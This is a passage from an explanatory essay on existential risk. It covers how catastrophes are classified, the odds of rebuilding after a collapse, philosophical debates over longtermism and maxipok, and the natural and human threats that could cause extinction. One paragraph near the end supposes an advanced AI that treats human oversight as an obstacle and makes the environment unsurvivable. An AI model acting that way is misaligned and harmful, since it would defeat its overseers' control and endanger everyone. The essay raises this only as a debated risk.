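He then divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site about the most effective ways of doing good, lists the three types in its entry on the subject: undesired dystopias, which nobody wants; enforced dystopias, which some want; and desired dystopias, which most want. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* describes an enforced dystopia. Bostrom's ruinous competition would produce an undesired one if all the competitors would rather stop but none could stop alone without losing out. Ord's examples of desired dystopias include a world that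 locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that never recognises some serious injustice.

Ord's tree has no technological threshold. It classes a tyranny that forbids research and a tyranny that masters every possible technology as enforced dystopias, whereas Bostrom would class the first as plateauing and the second as a flawed realisation. Ord's division is probably more useful to somebody trying to prevent these outcomes, because an enforced dystopia has opponents inside it, an undesired one calls for cooperation, and hardly anybody in a desired one is trying to end it. Bostrom's division is more useful for estimating how much of the possible future has been lost.

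### Five hard cases

In Arepo's case, a civilisation lives happily on Earth until the Sun dies. If its technology stays at roughly today's level, this counts as a crunch under Bostrom's 2002 scheme and as plateauing under his 2013 one, however peaceful, healthy and fair the civilisation is. Ord similarly argues that if humanity's potential is far greater than what it has now, locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe. He gives the irrevocable abandonment of technological progress as an example.

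"Dystopia" still seems an odd word for such a world, since its inhabitants have much of what people value. The word fits only if "little or no value" means little compared with what might have been. Readers who think a fair and healthy Earth is already most of what anyone could hope for can therefore accept Ord's definition and dispute his estimate of how good the alternatives would be. With Bostrom's classes, they would instead have to reject technological maturity as the threshold.

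Bostrom's example of unconsummated realisation is a machine civilisation with enormous wealth but no consciousness, and so, arguably, nobody to enjoy it. He defines "humanity" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and "intelligent" as able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. None of these seems to require consciousness, so humanity in this technical sense would survive, but value would be lost.

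Ord's classification also depends on how the outcome came about. If people deliberately replaced themselves with such machines without realising how much less valuable the machines were, he would call the result a desired dystopia. If the machines killed everyone against their will, extinction would be the more natural label, although the two worlds might be identical a century later.

Neither Bostrom nor Ord defines humanity by its present biology, so neither would consider it a catastrophe if humanity became the wiser and kinder successors that Torres imagined. Bostrom adds that permanently ruling out any such change might be one.

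But people can admire the wrong thing. Bostrom imagines a perfectly reliable genie who offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a dismally flawed future that only looked best at the time. Ord's desired dystopias include this kind of mistake, so admiration for the descendants matters only if they deserve it.

Bostrom changed his position on extinction that people freely choose. In 2002 he wrote that if it really were better not to exist, collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster, though a mistaken collective suicide would. His 2013 definition includes any extinction before technological maturity, whether or not the choice was wise. But he suggested in a note that humanity should ideally gain the means of ending itself in case long and careful deliberation favoured a quick end, which he thought fairly unlikely. His scheme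 would not require that decision to count as a catastrophe if a mature civilisation made it correctly.

Ord considers who wants an outcome only when classifying dystopias, so he classifies a chosen extinction like any other. Greaves's expected-value test gives an answer closer to Bostrom's 2002 one, because extinction destroys no expected value if the future it prevents would not have been worth having.

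In the last case, a few thousand people survive a world war. If their descendants die out within a few generations, this is extinction under all the schemes, though it is unclear whether it was sudden enough to be a bang. If the descendants live on but never regain civilisation, it is a crunch, an unrecovered collapse or an unrecoverable collapse, depending on the scheme. If they regain it with their prospects intact, the war was not an existential catastrophe. The classification therefore depends on the factual question of whether survivors would rebuild.

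### Whether survivors would rebuild

The risk of unrecoverable collapse is the chance that civilisation collapses multiplied by the chance that it then never recovers. If the chance of collapse were 10%, the risk would be 0.3% with a 3% chance of no recovery, and 5% with a 50% chance. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that views on these odds seem to influence whether large amounts of money and talent go towards work on collapse.

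Bostrom expected that somebody would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse, so any claim that a collapse would be permanent needs an explanation. Possible explanations are that the survivors lack some essential resource, that their gene pool degenerates, or that they cannot forget a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki add that an assessment must specify which capacities survivors need to regain for civilisation to count as restored, and that survivors could recover without recreating today's institutions.

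The researcher Luisa Rodriguez made one of the more detailed attempts at an estimate while working under Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to restart civilisation. She had considered the immediate danger separately, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. In one of its scenarios, several billion people survive the failure of food, water and power systems by using goods already in shops and stores. After a period of hoarding and violence, the remaining goods keep a smaller number alive for one to ten years. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, also considers survival likely in *Civilisation resilience*, partly because a population needs very few people to remain genetically viable, but it warns that there has been very little research.

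For the longer term, Rodriguez assumed that the survivors' descendants would fall all the way back to hunting and gathering. She expected farming to return quickly, since people in several regions had invented it independently once the climate settled after the last ice age. Industry was harder to judge because the industrial revolution happened only once. It may have needed rare conditions, but trade and the exchange of ideas already connected much of the world by then, so one revolution could spread before another had time to start. Some historians also think that the Roman Empire and Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising.

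She modelled the wait for industry as exponential, so the chance of industrialising in the next year stays the same however long people have waited. Her main estimate was an average wait of 10,000 years, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000. A pessimistic version, which assumed Britain had been very lucky, gave an average of 90,000 years.

She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would be:

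| What changes the second time | Effect on speed |
|---|---|
| Leftover tools and machines, but fewer natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility towards technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster. This reduces the wait to between 100 and 3,700 years on her main estimate, and to between 1,000 and 33,000 on the pessimistic one. The remaining danger is that some natural disaster kills everyone first. Her percentages fit the formula for a race between two random events:

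P(recovery comes first) = L / (L + m)

Here L is the average time until natural extinction and m is the average time until recovery. The long survival of our genus, *Homo*, suggests that L is at least 870,000 years. If L is 870,000 years and m is 30,000 years, the chance of recovery is 97%, the low end of her range of 97% to 99.99%. If L were only 14,000 years, with the same m, the chance would be 32%, but 14,000 years is almost certainly too short, according to the study she took it from.

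The largest factor in the table is surviving institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the pessimistic wait could be as long as 165,000 years, which would lower the chance of recovery to about 84%. A more serious weakness is that the formula uses an exponential wait, which always ends eventually, so it assumes that nothing permanently prevents recovery. Its results can therefore show that survivors would probably have enough time to rebuild, but not that rebuilding would be possible.

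Rodriguez relied on evidence about knowledge and resources. She counted about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and thought that many of their books could last for centuries. But people have lost useful skills even when examples survived, as when Europeans largely forgot how to build in concrete and did not recover the skill until 1824, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small populations are especially likely to lose skills because they produce fewer pupils who surpass their teachers.

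A lack of fuel could be another obstacle. Rodriguez notes that in 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice Britain's output in 1850, and that charcoal could replace some of the coal. The video channel A Happier World gives a more worrying account in its summary of a chapter by the philosopher William MacAskill. The summary says survivors would probably reindustrialise even if 99% of humanity died, since 80 million people would remain, about as many as were alive in 2500 BC. But it adds that easily accessible coal is disappearing, and that industrialising without it would be extremely hard. Both accounts could be right, because Rodriguez acknowledges that her argument describes resources as they are now.

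Past recoveries are only limited reassurance. A Happier World notes that Hiroshima regained its population within ten years of the atomic bomb, while Rome took about 1,400 years to return to its ancient peak. But Hiroshima was part of a country and world that still functioned, and no known disaster has killed more than a fifth of humanity. *Update on civilizational collapse research* is more optimistic than Rodriguez and expects full recovery from most collapses within decades or a couple of centuries. This may be partly because it considers collapses in which people lose key technologies, while she assumed they would lose farming as well.

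When Rodriguez published her draft, more than two years after writing it, she warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong and said that she had become more pessimistic, mainly because of climate change. Her formula leaves out lasting obstacles such as extreme warming, which could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers and would keep temperatures above present levels for hundreds of thousands of years.

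Two essays in the 2025 anthology *Essays on Longtermism* challenge another assumption, that a small population will grow back. Michael Geruso and Dean Spears, and separately Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, argue that human populations do not automatically grow as rapidly as they have in recent centuries. Geruso and Spears also argue that technological progress depends on having enough people. If they are right, a small group could survive for a very long time without ever growing large enough to rebuild an industrial society.

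The odds of recovering from a collapse also depend on preparation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, with one number for how much they preserve and another for how long recovery takes. Stores of practical knowledge would help a civilisation preserve more and recover faster, as would seed collections such as the Svalbard vault, which holds more than a million samples. The model is useful for comparing such measures, but its recovery numbers are not evidence of what real survivors would manage.

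The researcher Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but cannot be ruled out. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, since they might be much worse than today's. A civilisation that regained all its technology could therefore still end up in one of Ord's dystopias.

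## Why losing the whole future is thought uniquely bad, and who disagrees

Grouping extinction with unrecoverable collapse makes sense only if the loss of the future is what matters most about both. The best-known argument for this view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes in *Reasons and Persons* (1984): peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

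Parfit was counting the future that extinction would prevent, as well as the deaths. He would be wrong if only deaths counted. With eight billion people alive, the 99% war would kill about 7.9 billion, and killing everyone else would add only 80 million. But the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants might still have the rest of that history.

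### From the comparison to a rule

Bostrom built a general argument about priorities on the same thought. It needs four premises:

1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, an enormous number of people could live in the future, and their lives would usually be good.
2. A good life has the same value whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person exists yet. Two such lives have twice the value of one.
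3. An existential catastrophe would prevent nearly all of these lives or nearly all of their value.
4. People who want to do good impartially should compare actions by expected value, even when the probabilities are tiny.

Bostrom adopts the second premise as a simplifying assumption and does not try to settle the philosophical dispute about it. He supports the first with estimates. If Earth could sustain a billion people at a time for a billion years, about 10^16 lives of normal length would be possible. Settling space would allow at least 10^34 years of human life. If most future minds ran on computers instead of brains, he puts the minimum at 10^54 years of experience, or about 10^52 lives of normal length.

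Even with the smallest of these numbers, 10^16 lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10^-8) is worth 100 million lives. Bostrom infers that one might rank the slightest reduction in existential risk above the certain saving of a billion people. He adds that saving those people would almost certainly matter more for its effect on existential risk, whether good or bad, than for its direct benefit to them.

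Bostrom therefore proposes a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and accepts that there are other moral ends. Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Nobody can remove every existential risk, so the worst possible result of any action is that humanity ends soon, and Bostrom points out that maximin then implies that everyone should start partying.

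### What people say when asked

Parfit was guessing about what most people think, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested his guess in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They lowered the death toll in his middle outcome from 99% to 80% to make recovery more plausible, and replaced the war with an unspecified catastrophe. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. The researchers asked only these participants whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying, and counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction uniquely bad.

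Participants saw one of five versions. The control version described only the three outcomes. In another, the victims were zebras, and in a third, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. In the fourth, participants were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover unless everybody died. In the last, they were told that humanity, if it survived, would eventually enjoy a very long future that was better than today in every way.

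| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | | |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The percentages cover only those who gave the expected ranking, and a blank means the researchers did not give that version to that group.

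Parfit's guess was right, but the answers varied greatly with the wording. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The results for zebras support this, since participants presumably felt less for the victims. The sterility version is weaker evidence, because the American increase was small enough to be due to chance. The reminder may also have led some participants to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

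The wonderful-future version is more revealing about values because it left no doubt that survivors would recover and their descendants would live well. Even so, a quarter of the British participants and a third of the Americans thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference. Some may have misread the question, but others probably disagree with Parfit about what matters.

People who think extinction would be bad may also not put preventing it first. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which about two-thirds or more of American and Chinese participants said that extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than a tenth said it would be good. But Americans ranked preventing it below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put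 the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be 30% before prevention became society's top priority. On Bostrom's premises, a far smaller chance would be enough to make prevention the top priority.

### People who may never exist

Someone can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still reject his conclusion by denying that the future people he counts matter morally. On one family of views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist cannot be worse off. The war that kills 99% of people is then almost as bad as the one that kills everyone. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births.

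Many people seem undecided about whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

Parfit raised a difficulty for such views. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are later born. If governments use up the world's resources now, people two centuries from now may live badly, but those people would never have existed under a better policy. If their lives are still worth living, the wasteful policy has made nobody worse off. It still seems wrong, which suggests that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone in particular.

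This reply doesn't fully establish Bostrom's second premise. One can believe that whoever lives in the future should live well without believing that it is better for more people to live. But this position has its own problem, because most people who hold it also think it would be wrong to create a life of unrelieved misery. If miserable lives make a future worse and happy ones don't make it better, then any future with a few miserable people in it looks worse than extinction.

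Giving future lives less weight than present ones would do little to weaken the argument. If a future life counted for only a millionth of a present one, Bostrom's 10^16 lives would still count for as much as ten billion present ones, more than everybody now alive. Discounting avoids his conclusion only if possible people count for almost nothing.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

In Cremer and Kemp's version of the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a man who claims to be a wizard asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Even if Pascal puts the chance that the man is telling the truth at only one in a quadrillion, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 happy days, so by that measure he should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny chances of vast value outweigh everything else. Cremer and Kemp object that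 Bostrom's argument works in the same way, because any risk to so large a future, however improbable, seems to require action.

One common reply is that the total risk isn't tiny. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. But the relevant figure is how much a given project would change the risk, which could be minute even when the total is large. Cremer and Kemp also object that pointing to one supposedly likely threat doesn't show how to treat the very unlikely ones.

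Another reply is to set an upper limit on how good the world can be. A tiny chance of a vast future would then never justify a large enough certain sacrifice. The idea fits some strong intuitions, as MacAskill and Assadi (2026) acknowledge in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They imagine a future with a hundred billion happy and free people at any one time and no war or environmental ruin. If that future were guaranteed, they say, they would not accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for any better one.

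But they also find serious problems with a limit. Whether an action is worthwhile today would depend on how well ancient or alien civilisations had fared, because their welfare would affect how close the total already was to the limit. It is also hard to believe that badness has a limit, since a hell ten times larger seems roughly ten times worse. Limiting only goodness would bring back fanaticism in another form, because even a minute chance of a vast hell could outweigh every good future and make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

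Some philosophers defend fanaticism instead. Cremer and Kemp accept that there are good reasons to do so, but suggest that in practice researchers should not devote resources to risks below a simple threshold of plausibility. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The dispute matters less when a threat has a substantial probability and people can substantially reduce it, because preventing such a threat is worthwhile even if only people now alive count.

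### Why high risk can make prevention less valuable

Bostrom's figures describe how many people could live if humanity lasted a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad asks whether it is likely to last that long. In *High risk, low reward*, he accepts expected value for the sake of argument, and his case is compatible with adding up the value of future lives. He notes that writers who think it astronomically important to reduce existential risk often also believe that the risk is very high, and he argues that these two beliefs are in tension. For example, the median participant at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%.

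His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, assumes that every century humanity survives is worth the same amount, v, that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, and that no other kind of existential catastrophe occurs. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If v is the value of one century of human life, the future is worth only 4v when the risk is 20% per century, but 999v when it is 0.1%.

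Suppose that someone can halve this century's risk from 20% to 10%, but cannot affect later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gains v for the century itself and then faces a future worth 4v, so survival is worth 5v. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 90% therefore raises the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v, a gain of only 0.5v.

Halving a risk of 2% gains the same amount. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, and survival is worth v/r, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future saved is also likely to be shorter, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

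Half a century of human life at today's population is still a great deal, roughly four billion full lives. But if surviving this century guaranteed Bostrom's smallest estimate of 10^16 future lives, the same ten-point cut in risk would be worth 10^15 lives, 250,000 times as much. That estimate requires humanity to last for ten million centuries. At 20% risk per century, humanity's chance of lasting even fifty centuries is about one in 70,000.

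Thorstad tries several changes to the model, and most of them still don't produce astronomical values. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in a 20% risk gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the gain is 4.5v. Even cutting the risk by 90% in every future century would gain only 45v.

The change that makes the biggest difference is to assume that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that a civilisation might acquire the power to destroy itself, pass through a "time of perils", and then become safe. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a lower level, s, for ever. The gain from cutting this century's risk by a fraction f becomes:

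fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and is always small. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, and it can be very large. With a risk of 20% during the dangerous period, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth:

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
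|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The dangerous period must therefore be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of death on each day of a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first person should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might do better to enjoy the time left.

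Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall as far as the argument needs. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but he finds little detail in their work about how this would happen or how much it would help. He considers the possibility that nations unite and care about everyone's safety instead of only their own. A country with 5% of the world's people would then care about at most twenty times as many people, and the argument needs risk to fall by a much larger factor.

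Thorstad thinks an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner is better. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rational society would eventually spend enough on safety to drive existential risk towards zero. But in Aschenbrenner's model the risk comes from consumption, while people who think the risk is high mostly blame new technology. Research can both make society safer and create new dangers. Thorstad leaves aside the suggestion that advanced artificial intelligence might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single controller.

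The future can be worth a great deal even if his doubts are partly justified. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. If it does, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 16,000v, so the 1% chance alone contributes 160v. How much weight to give that chance depends partly on one's attitude to fanaticism, though it is far larger than the mugger's.

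### Futures between safe and lost

Under maxipok, every outcome that avoids existential catastrophe counts as "OK". MacAskill and Assadi argue that following this principle can lead to bad decisions. In their example, terrorists may soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently restrict freedom and diversity, and make the future 5% less valuable.

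Suppose that without such a government humanity has a 99% chance of surviving, and that the future is worth 100 if it does. The expected value is then 0.99 × 100 = 99. With the government, humanity is certain to survive, but the future is worth only 95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice despite the four-point drop in expected value, because it makes an existential catastrophe less likely and the 5% loss is too small to count as one.

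The rule would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom himself had written that existential risk would be a less useful concept if futures varied continuously in value. In support of Dichotomy, he suggested that many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded.

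They also consider the idea that the best use of resources is so much better than any likely alternative that every other future is almost worthless by comparison. They take no position on this, but argue that Dichotomy would not follow even if it were true. Different groups might settle different parts of space, and only some might use their share well. The future's value could then fall anywhere between nothing and the maximum, depending on how much territory those groups controlled.

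MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, had already compared the possible gains from survival and from improvement. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a future in which it does would be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

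These figures are close to MacAskill's own views, but the 10% is at least as speculative as Bostrom's estimates. It depends on the assumption that the best feasible future is so good that even a future that is wonderful by ordinary standards might fall far short of it. MacAskill also admits that improving a distant future may be much harder than preventing a disaster, so he claims only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

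In the online discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of MacAskill and Assadi's case, one reader objected that a rule of thumb cannot be false and should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules. They also suggested a weaker and more plausible form of Dichotomy, in which most permanent changes for the worse would destroy over 90% of the future's value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. Another reader thought that dividing space between very many groups would make the future's overall value more predictable, because good and bad territories would average out. Preventing extinction before the division would then be the main way to make a difference.

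A third reply was that improving the future beyond survival is politically harder than ensuring survival, because it requires saying what would improve it. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should shape its future.

### Whose values the category carries

Cremer and Kemp think the usual definitions of existential risk assume an answer to that question without most people having been consulted. They call the field's dominant approach "techno-utopian" and identify three beliefs in it. Transhumanism favours transforming human beings through technology. Total utilitarianism is the view that people should maximise total well-being, so that adding happy people makes the world better. Strong longtermism, in their account, holds that the long-run effects of an action can matter so much that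 people should choose what to do based on them.

Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs explain why Bostrom's concept includes the case Arepo objected to, a civilisation that lives well on Earth without much technical progress. They expect many people to find it hard to accept that this belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people hold all three beliefs is suggestive. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. This shows who joins such an association but not how many other people share its beliefs, and Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows. They also say that an unpopular view may still be correct. They object to letting a small and powerful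 group decide which risks everyone else should run, especially since the same values help to attract the field's donors.

Ord's definition seems more neutral because it leaves humanity's potential unspecified. He proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level and then hold a "Long Reflection" about the future it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that people need some idea of humanity's potential before they can tell what threatens it. They accept that nearly everyone would want to avoid an asteroid impact, but expect much less agreement about outcomes other than extinction.

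They also fear that the argument could be used to justify terrible things. If the slightest reduction in existential risk is worth more than a billion lives, sacrificing a billion living people might seem acceptable. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers they later kept, and the end of humanity would be the greatest emergency. Cremer and Kemp cite a paper in which Bostrom discusses constant worldwide surveillance as a protection against dangerous inventions. They warn that such recommendations could help create the dystopias that researchers want to prevent.

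MacAskill answers part of this by arguing that wanting a better long-term future does not commit anyone to maximising it by any means. One can care about future people and still think that nobody may do certain things to people alive now. This lets individual believers avoid the worst conclusions, but Cremer and Kemp worry mainly about what governments might do with the idea.

Cremer and Kemp suggest that scientists could study what might cause a global catastrophe or human extinction without first settling how bad extinction would be or what kind of society is best. They want researchers to state their moral and factual assumptions openly, bring in people with different values and backgrounds, and adopt better methods of risk assessment from other fields. They would also put proposed policies to assemblies of ordinary citizens, arguing that diverse groups tend to make fewer mistakes and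 that voters are unlikely to approve of sacrificing themselves for a remote utopia.

Democratic assemblies are limited here because the people with most at stake in an existential catastrophe may not have been born yet. Thorstad mentions partial solutions, such as citizens' assemblies and official commissioners that represent future generations. Somebody would still have to decide how much future people's interests should count, which is also the question in dispute over Bostrom's second premise.

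### Other reasons to fear extinction

People who reject total utilitarianism can also have reasons to fear extinction. Thorstad lists other losses that philosophers have described. Extinction would leave human projects unfinished for ever and end every family, nation and culture. There would be no more art, science, music or philosophy. A person can also believe that humanity is valuable in itself and should continue, without believing that a larger population would be better. Ord appeals to duties between generations and to virtues, such as prudence, that a civilisation can have or lack.

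Ordinary people give similar reasons. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die.

Cremer and Kemp agree that many ethical theories condemn extinction, but they deny that these theories also support the claim that nearly all value lies in the distant future. This matters because the other reasons for condemning extinction often lead to different priorities. A duty to future generations might extend only to the next few, and someone who believes humanity has intrinsic value might be satisfied with a modest population that never left Earth. People who mainly fear the loss of cultures and unfinished projects have good reason to prevent a war that kills everyone, but nearly as much reason to prevent Parfit's war that kills 99% of people, because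 most cultures and projects would end in that one too.

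## Natural and human-caused threats

An asteroid could kill everyone, as could the war Parfit imagined, and the future lost would be the same. But the cause greatly affects how people estimate a danger and what they can do about it, so writers on existential risk usually sort threats into natural and human-caused, or anthropogenic, ones. Natural risks come from outside human activity, while anthropogenic risks arise from it, whether by accident, by intent or as a side effect.

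Most researchers conclude that human activity now poses a greater danger to humanity than natural hazards do. Humanity's very long record of surviving natural hazards is fairly good evidence that the risk of extinction from them is low. Humanity has hardly any such record with its own inventions, so the claim that human activity is more dangerous depends on much weaker evidence.

### Threats from nature

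The leading explanation for the death of the dinosaurs is an asteroid ten kilometres across that hit the Earth about 66 million years ago. Bostrom thought in 2002 that an asteroid or comet would probably have to be more than one kilometre across to end human life, and more likely between three and ten. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites estimates that an asteroid of at least one kilometre hits the Earth about every 500,000 years, and one of at least five kilometres about every six million.

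In an average century, the chance of an impact by an asteroid at least one kilometre across is about 1 in 5,000. The chance is much lower for the coming century, because astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids above that size. *Extinction of the human species* gives Ord's estimate of 1 in 120,000. Some scholars think groups of people would survive even an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

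A supervolcano is a volcano that can throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material in one eruption. A 2004 study estimated that such eruptions happen about every 1.1 million years, but a 2018 study put the interval at 17,000 years. The Toba eruption in Indonesia, 74,000 years ago, was the largest of the past two million years. More recent evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption nearly wiped out humanity, a claim some researchers have made. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most other great apes show no sign of a population crash at the time.

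Flood basalts, a rarer volcanic danger, are enormous outpourings of lava that continue for hundreds of thousands of years and occur once every 20 to 30 million years. They probably played a large part in three of the five greatest mass extinctions. Even rarer is a nearby supernova (an exploding star) or gamma-ray burst (a brief, extremely powerful flash of radiation), which could destroy much of the ozone layer. Estimates of how often this happens range from once every 100 million years to once every 500 million years.

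Natural disease has killed far more people in recorded history than any of these. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. By one estimate, epidemics brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas. To cause extinction by itself, though, a disease would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. *Extinction of the human species* found no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this, although disease might finish off a population that something else had already weakened.

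### Threats from human activity

In 2023 the world had about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from a peak of over 70,000 in the 1980s. Most of the danger to people far from the fighting comes from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail. One group of modellers estimates that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people, and that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion. Another group expects less soot to reach the upper atmosphere, which would make the effects milder. Even under the higher estimate, billions would survive, so a nuclear war would probably cause extinction only in combination with other disasters.

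Engineered pathogens worry many researchers more than natural ones because a designer could combine properties that rarely occur together in nature. Bostrom's 2002 example was a form of mousepox that Australian scientists created by accident while trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice. It killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and the scientists published the result openly. The virus did not affect humans, but some people suspected a similar change could make smallpox deadlier.

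States have run large biological weapons programmes, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make an anthrax weapon. More recently proposed threats include mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Specialists still disagree greatly about the chance of extinction. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie consider extinction caused mainly by an engineered pathogen extremely unlikely, while Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the next century.

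The risk from climate change depends largely on how far the Earth warms when carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C in its sixth assessment, which lowered the estimated probability of the most extreme outcomes but did not rule them out. In one model, very high concentrations of carbon dioxide break up a type of low cloud that reflects sunlight, and the planet warms by a further 8°C.

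Ord and MacAskill both think climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Luke Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have hardly explored the worst cases, including those in which climate change makes other threats worse. Baum (2024) also argues in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* that some earlier work understated the case for concern.

Advanced artificial intelligence could contribute to catastrophe by making war more destructive or speeding up dangerous research in fields such as biology. Writers link extinction most directly to loss of control over a system that plans better than people do and has goals that conflict with theirs. Such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle, or change the environment in ways that people could not survive. Many leading researchers take this possibility seriously, while many others think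 it highly unlikely.

### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimate how high the total natural risk could be, given how long humanity has survived. Their estimate includes hazards that nobody has discovered, which a sum of the known hazards would leave out.

Suppose that the chance of natural extinction is the same every year, and call it m. The chance of surviving for T years is then:

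P(survival) = e^(−mT)

The oldest widely accepted fossils of anatomically modern humans, from Ethiopia, are about 195,000 years old, or roughly 200,000. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 every year, the chance of surviving for 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. Humanity's survival is therefore almost impossible to reconcile with the first rate, but only rather unlikely under the second.

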